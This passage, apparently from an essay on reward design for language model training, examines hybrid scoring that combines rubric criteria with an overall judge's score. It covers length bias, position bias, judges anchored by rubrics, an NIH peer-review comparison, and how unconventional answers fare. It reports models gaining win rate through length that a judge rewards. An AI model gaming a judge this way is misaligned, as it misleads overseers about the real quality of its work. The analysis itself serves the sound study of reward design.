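| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written rubrics, plus new criteria from comparisons with the initial model | 54.0% | 31.5% |

Training on an overall score raised the win rate by 12.2 points, but the gain disappeared after the adjustment for length, which supports the objection. However, the human-written rubrics had almost the same result, so replacing overall scores with criteria did not solve the problem. Averaging the two would not solve it either, because averaging cancels errors only when they differ between the two scores.

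The criteria written during training did better, perhaps because some of them explicitly rewarded avoiding excessive detail and long lists. A developer can also limit length directly, as Goel and colleagues did for research plans.

Hybrid scoring can also count the same bias twice. In Weng and colleagues' method, a single model marks the criteria and gives the overall score, so a bias toward a certain style may raise both numbers. Using judges from different companies would reduce this risk. Jia and colleagues guard against another bias, in which a judge favors whichever answer comes first. When testing their judge, they show it each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

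NIH's records provide an unusual test for favoritism among people, because the same reviewers give both criterion scores and an overall score. Black applicants received worse overall scores on average than white applicants. If reviewers' freedom in setting the overall score had let in additional bias, a racial gap should have remained between applicants with the same criterion scores. *NIH peer review* found that the criterion scores completely accounted for the difference. Overall judgment apparently did not add to the disparity, but scoring by criteria had not removed it. The result doesn't show how much of the disparity came from bias and how much from other differences between the applications.

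Another problem is that the list may determine what the overall judge looks for if the judge reads it first. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of models mostly preferred the rubric-trained model's medical answers when the panel had the rubrics, and the untrained model's when it did not. Part of this reversal must come from the panel following its instructions, but it shows how strongly a list can change a judge's verdict.

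An independent score, like the one Weng and colleagues use, avoids this kind of anchoring. But a judge that hasn't read the list may miss something on it, such as a medical danger. Weng and colleagues did not compare their independent score with one from a judge that had read the list, so their results don't show which effect matters more.

### Excellent answers that break the pattern

Hybrid scoring has had little testing on unconventional answers, where it is most needed. RewardBench v2 covers factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and similar matters, where the better answer is usually better for a familiar reason. The tests that Weng and colleagues used after training don't identify which answers are unconventional either.

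Their training data included 3,000 invented requests for advice in fields such as business operations and urban planning. Each was meant to leave out critical information that would be risky to decide without. The bookshop's uncertain lease is a problem of this kind. But none of the five benchmarks they used after training was designed to test such advice, so the results don't show whether the overall score helped the model learn to recommend getting the missing information before deciding.

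Boudreau and colleagues found that grant reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, so an overall judge might also mark down an unconventional answer. The hybrid reward would then penalize the answer twice, once through the criteria and once through the overall judgment. No value of a would help, because the weight condition requires the overall judge to prefer the unusual answer.

When the overall judge does prefer B, averaging the scores hides the useful fact that they disagree. B's scores of 0.375 and 0.95 average to 0.66, the same as for a dull answer that gets 0.66 on both. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't treat cases of strong disagreement differently.

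A developer could instead send those answers to a skilled reader. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $7.50 per comparison. At that rate, checking the 80 largest disagreements among 4,000 requests would cost $600, or 2% of the cost of checking all of them. Many of the 80 would probably be weak answers that the overall judge liked for their polish. The reader could reject those and give full credit to an answer like B.
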